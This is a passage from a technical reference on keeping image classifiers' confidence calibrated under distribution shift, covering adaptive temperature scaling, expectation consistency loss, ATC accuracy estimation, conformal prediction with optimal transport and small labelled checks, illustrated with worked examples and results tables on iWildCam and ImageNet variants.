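For example, suppose the two temperatures are 1.5 and 5. If mean confidence falls from 90% to 72%, α is 0.8 and the new temperature is 1.74. If confidence doesn't fall, the temperature stays at 1.5, so ACE barely affects calibration on familiar images. Batches of 64 unlabelled images gave similar results to the full test set, so ACE doesn't need a large sample.

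The table gives ECE in points for a ResNet-50 on iWildCam and a ResNet-152 on ImageNet and its variants.

| Test images | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | With ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar cameras | 14.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 13.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 9.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet, sketches | 24.6 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| ImageNet, photographs chosen to fool a classifier | 50.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

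On images from iWildCam's new cameras, ordinary temperature scaling lowers ECE by almost 9 points, and ACE lowers it by less than one point more. This fits the earlier finding that calibration errors on iWildCam are similar at familiar and new cameras, so the same correction works for both. ACE's extra gain is small enough that a different choice of cameras might reverse it.

ACE is likely to undercorrect on unseen subtypes because confidence falls only slightly on them. In Su and colleagues' results for Living-17, mean confidence fell from 93.4% to 84.4%, which would make α about 0.90. Even with an infinitely high T_hard, ACE could then raise the temperature by only 11%, far less than the increase required for the unseen subtypes in that study.

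Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, use the unlabelled images during training instead. They start from the fact that confidence stays calibrated under covariate shift if, at each confidence level, the average chance of being right is the same for familiar and new images. This condition is weaker than the one behind importance weighting, since the two sets of images can otherwise look completely different. For the confidence in the predicted class, the loss is:

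loss = Σ_b (share of new images in bin b) · |r_b(familiar) − r_b(new)|

Here b is a confidence bin and r_b is the average estimated chance that predictions in the bin are right. An extra output layer supplies these estimates, and training combines this loss with ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose the bin around 0.9 contains half of the new images, and r_b is 0.88 for familiar images and 0.70 for new ones. The bin adds 0.09 to the loss, which training can reduce by lowering confidence on the less reliable images.

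The extra layer is also the method's weak point, because it learns only from familiar labels. If it confidently mistakes a white wolf for a fox, r_b will be high for the wolf too, and the loss won't reveal the error.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on three collections of digits, two handwritten and one of house numbers. They trained on two and tested on the third. The table gives ECE in points for LeNet-5, a small early network.

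| New dataset | No recalibration | Importance weighting | Best other method without new labels | Expectation consistency | Trained with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten) | 27.3 | 26.9 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS (handwritten) | 22.9 | 21.8 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.9 | 63.7 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |

Importance weighting barely helped on the handwritten digits and made calibration slightly worse on the house numbers. The new loss did much better than importance weighting, but it beat the best alternative by only one or two points. It left a large error on the house numbers, whereas the version trained with labels from the new dataset had almost none. The other experiments used sketches, paintings and cartoons, so the method's effect at new camera locations is unknown.

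### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer may only want to know whether accuracy has fallen far enough to stop using the classifier. Garg and colleagues propose a simple estimate called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images below it equals the validation error rate. The share of new images below the same threshold is the estimated error rate in the new setting.

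The ten-image example from the start of this reference can serve as the validation set. Suppose the confidences are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.78, 0.71, 0.64, 0.59 and 0.53. The classifier is wrong on three of the ten images, so three confidences must fall below the threshold, which could be 0.68. Ten new unlabelled images have confidences of 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.83, 0.74, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.45. Five are above 0.68, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50% on the new images.

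Two simpler estimates use the mean confidence, which is 80% on the validation images and 72% on the new ones.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 72% | 72% |
| Validation accuracy minus the fall in confidence | 70% − (80% − 72%) | 62% |
| ATC | 5 of 10 images above 0.68 | 50% |

ATC estimates the number of errors without identifying which predictions are wrong. In the validation set, the wrong predictions are at ranks 3, 8 and 10, while the images below the threshold are at ranks 8, 9 and 10. ATC counts the confident error at rank 3 as correct and the correct prediction at rank 9 as an error, and the two mistakes cancel. The estimate is accurate in the new setting only if the number of errors above the threshold still equals the number of correct predictions below it. If an unfamiliar animal causes many confident errors, ATC will overestimate accuracy.

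Garg and colleagues tested the method on many kinds of shift, including BREEDS subtypes and datasets from WILDS, using either the largest softmax probability or negative entropy as the score. They found its estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Some earlier methods use several labelled domains to learn how accuracy relates to a measure of shift, but Garg and colleagues found that this relationship can vary greatly between kinds of shift.

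Simple estimates of accuracy can be far off on unseen subtypes. For Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 on Living-17, subtracting the fall in confidence from the accuracy on seen subtypes gives an estimate of 80.2% for unseen subtypes, but the actual accuracy was 56.8%. On camera-trap images, a fall in mean confidence was also a poor guide to when Jeon and colleagues' species classifiers needed an update.

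An accuracy estimate can also guide recalibration. In a variant of ACE, Zou and colleagues estimate the new error rate from the fall in mean confidence, then resample the validation set to match it. If the estimated accuracy were 62%, the developer would remove correctly classified images from the validation set until errors made up 38% of it, then fit the temperature on the remaining images. Any error in the accuracy estimate would therefore affect the fitted temperature.

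### Sets of labels with a promised coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each image and guarantees that the set will contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Researchers call this rate coverage, but this section uses the term "set coverage" to distinguish it from the share of images on which a selective classifier answers. A conformal system can have 90% set coverage while giving a set for every image.

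A common version of conformal prediction scores each label as one minus its softmax probability, so a higher score means a worse fit to the image. Suppose a developer wants sets that contain the correct label 80% of the time and has nine labelled calibration images. The correct labels' scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. The threshold is the score at rank (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.60, so each set includes every label with a probability of at least 40%. An image with 48% for "bobcat", 44% for "cat" and 8% for "raccoon" gets the set {bobcat, cat}.

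The 80% guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the nine calibration images, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores, ignoring ties. That score therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score. This requires the ten images to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change how likely they are. At a new camera, the correct label often has a lower probability and so a higher score. Its score then ranks near the top too often, and the sets miss the correct label more than 20% of the time.

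Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how badly the coverage guarantee fails. They set thresholds for 90% set coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then applied them to drawings, cartoons and other renditions of the same objects. The fixed cutoff in the table is the rule from the example. The adaptive rule adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a limit.

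| Network and rule | Set coverage, photographs → renditions | Mean set size, photographs → renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fixed cutoff | 90% → 50% | 2.1 → 3.4 |
| ResNet-50, adaptive | 90% → 71% | 9.1 → 26.6 |
| Vision transformer, fixed cutoff | 90% → 58% | 1.2 → 0.95 |
| Vision transformer, adaptive | 90% → 84% | 4.6 → 27.5 |

Harder images usually get larger sets, which users may take as a warning. But with the fixed cutoff, the transformer's sets became smaller on renditions. Their mean size was less than one label, so some sets were empty, and many others contained a single wrong label.

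The coverage guarantee also applies only to the average over all images, so coverage can fall short on rare species even without a shift. On PlantNet-300K, a plant photograph dataset with more than 1,000 species, set coverage was 90% overall but below 90% for 43% to 74% of the species, depending on the network and rule. Some of these shortfalls are due to chance, because many species have very few test images. Kasa and Taylor also tried a separate threshold for each species. With a ResNet-152 and the adaptive rule, this left only 2% of species below the target, but the average set contained 644 species.

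Conformal prediction can handle subgroup shift if the developer knows the groups. Suppose that, for prediction sets to contain the true label 90% of the time, they must include every label with a probability of at least 40% in a common group but at least 15% in a rare one. Using the 15% threshold for every image gives at least 90% coverage in both groups, and therefore in any mixture of them, but makes the sets for the common group larger than necessary. This doesn't help with an unseen subtype, because the developer has no labelled images from which to find its threshold.

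### Correcting the sets on iWildCam

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, try to restore set coverage with unlabelled images from the new setting. The correct label's score is unknown for each image, but it must be one of the possible labels' scores. For example, if the score is one minus the label's probability and the network gives "bear" 70%, "wolf" 20% and "fox" 10%, the correct label's score is 0.3, 0.8 or 0.9. Taking the lowest score from every image gives one distribution and taking the highest gives another, and the distribution of the correct labels' scores lies between them.

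From these limits, the researchers derive an upper bound on the gap in set coverage, averaged over all target rates. The bound uses optimal transport, which measures the distance between two distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. They then weight the labelled calibration images to make this bound as small as possible. A variant replaces the lowest score with that of a label drawn from the softmax probabilities, as if those were perfectly calibrated, and the highest score with that of a label drawn uniformly at random, as if the network's predictions were uninformative. The true distribution usually lies between these limits too, but this isn't certain.

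The method was tested on iWildCam with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled images from the new cameras. The target was 90% set coverage.

| Method | Labels from new cameras | Set coverage | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | 79.6% | 24 |
| Importance weighting | no | 80.3% | 26 |
| Optimal transport, lowest and highest scores | no | 85.2% | 38 |
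| Optimal transport, sampled labels | no | 88.2% | 46 |
| Larger sets when entropy is high | no | 95.2% | 80 |
| Calibration on new cameras | yes | 90.0% | 52 |

Optimal transport recovers most of the lost set coverage, while importance weighting recovers almost none. Importance weighting requires developers to estimate the weights from samples, which is hard when the two settings are far apart. The entropy method exceeds the coverage target but needs the largest sets. When the researchers also changed the species frequencies, the better version of optimal transport again reached 88.2% coverage, and the entropy method reached 88.6% with sets of about the same size.

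Valid prediction sets may still be too large to be useful. Even with labels from the new cameras, the average set contains 52 of the 182 classes, because this network often gives the correct species a very low probability. Reweighting changes how many classes enter a set but not their order, so smaller sets would require a better classifier.

Correia and Louizos warn that their method can reduce set coverage when there is little or no shift, and advise users to check for a shift first. The number of labelled calibration images matters more than the number of unlabelled ones. With only 30 calibration images, the method made little difference, and going beyond 1,000 unlabelled images brought no further gain.

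### Rejection thresholds and a few new labels

A system that abstains also depends on a threshold the developer chose using familiar images. After a shift, the same threshold may let through a larger share of errors. Unlabelled images show how many answers pass the threshold but not how many of those are wrong. The figures below are invented.

| | Familiar camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
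| Answered | 800 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 140 |
| Selective risk | 5% | 20% |

Without labels, the developer sees only that the system answers 70% of the images instead of 80%. This looks like appropriate caution, even though the error rate among answered images has quadrupled.

A small labelled sample would expose the problem. Suppose the developer checks 100 randomly chosen answers from the new camera and raises an alarm if at least 12 are wrong. If the true error rate is still 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.4%. If the error rate has risen to 20%, the chance of missing the problem is about 1.3%. Detecting smaller changes takes more labels. The developer would need thousands to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 7% with similar certainty.

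The same kind of sample can correct overconfidence. In the earlier two-class example, a temperature fitted on familiar images left the classifier 24 points overconfident on shifted ones, where it was right 60% of the time. With 50 labelled images from the new setting, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 7 points, so a temperature fitted to those labels would usually bring confidence much closer to the true accuracy. Labels also brought confidence closer to accuracy on unseen subtypes in Su and colleagues' study.

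Calibrating conformal prediction on 99 labelled images from the new setting restores the target coverage of 90% on average. The actual coverage varies with the choice of calibration images, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Labels can also improve the classifier itself. Santurkar and colleagues did this for unseen subtypes by retraining the last layer, though it took far more than a hundred labels.

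These calculations assume that the labelled images are independent. A hundred frames from five camera-trap bursts may be little more informative than five frames, so the developer should sample across bursts, days and cameras. A random sample can also miss rare species. If a species makes up 1% of the images, 100 independently chosen images have a 37% chance of including none of it. To check the classifier's confidence on that species, the developer needs to search specifically for its images, including among those the classifier has labelled as something else.
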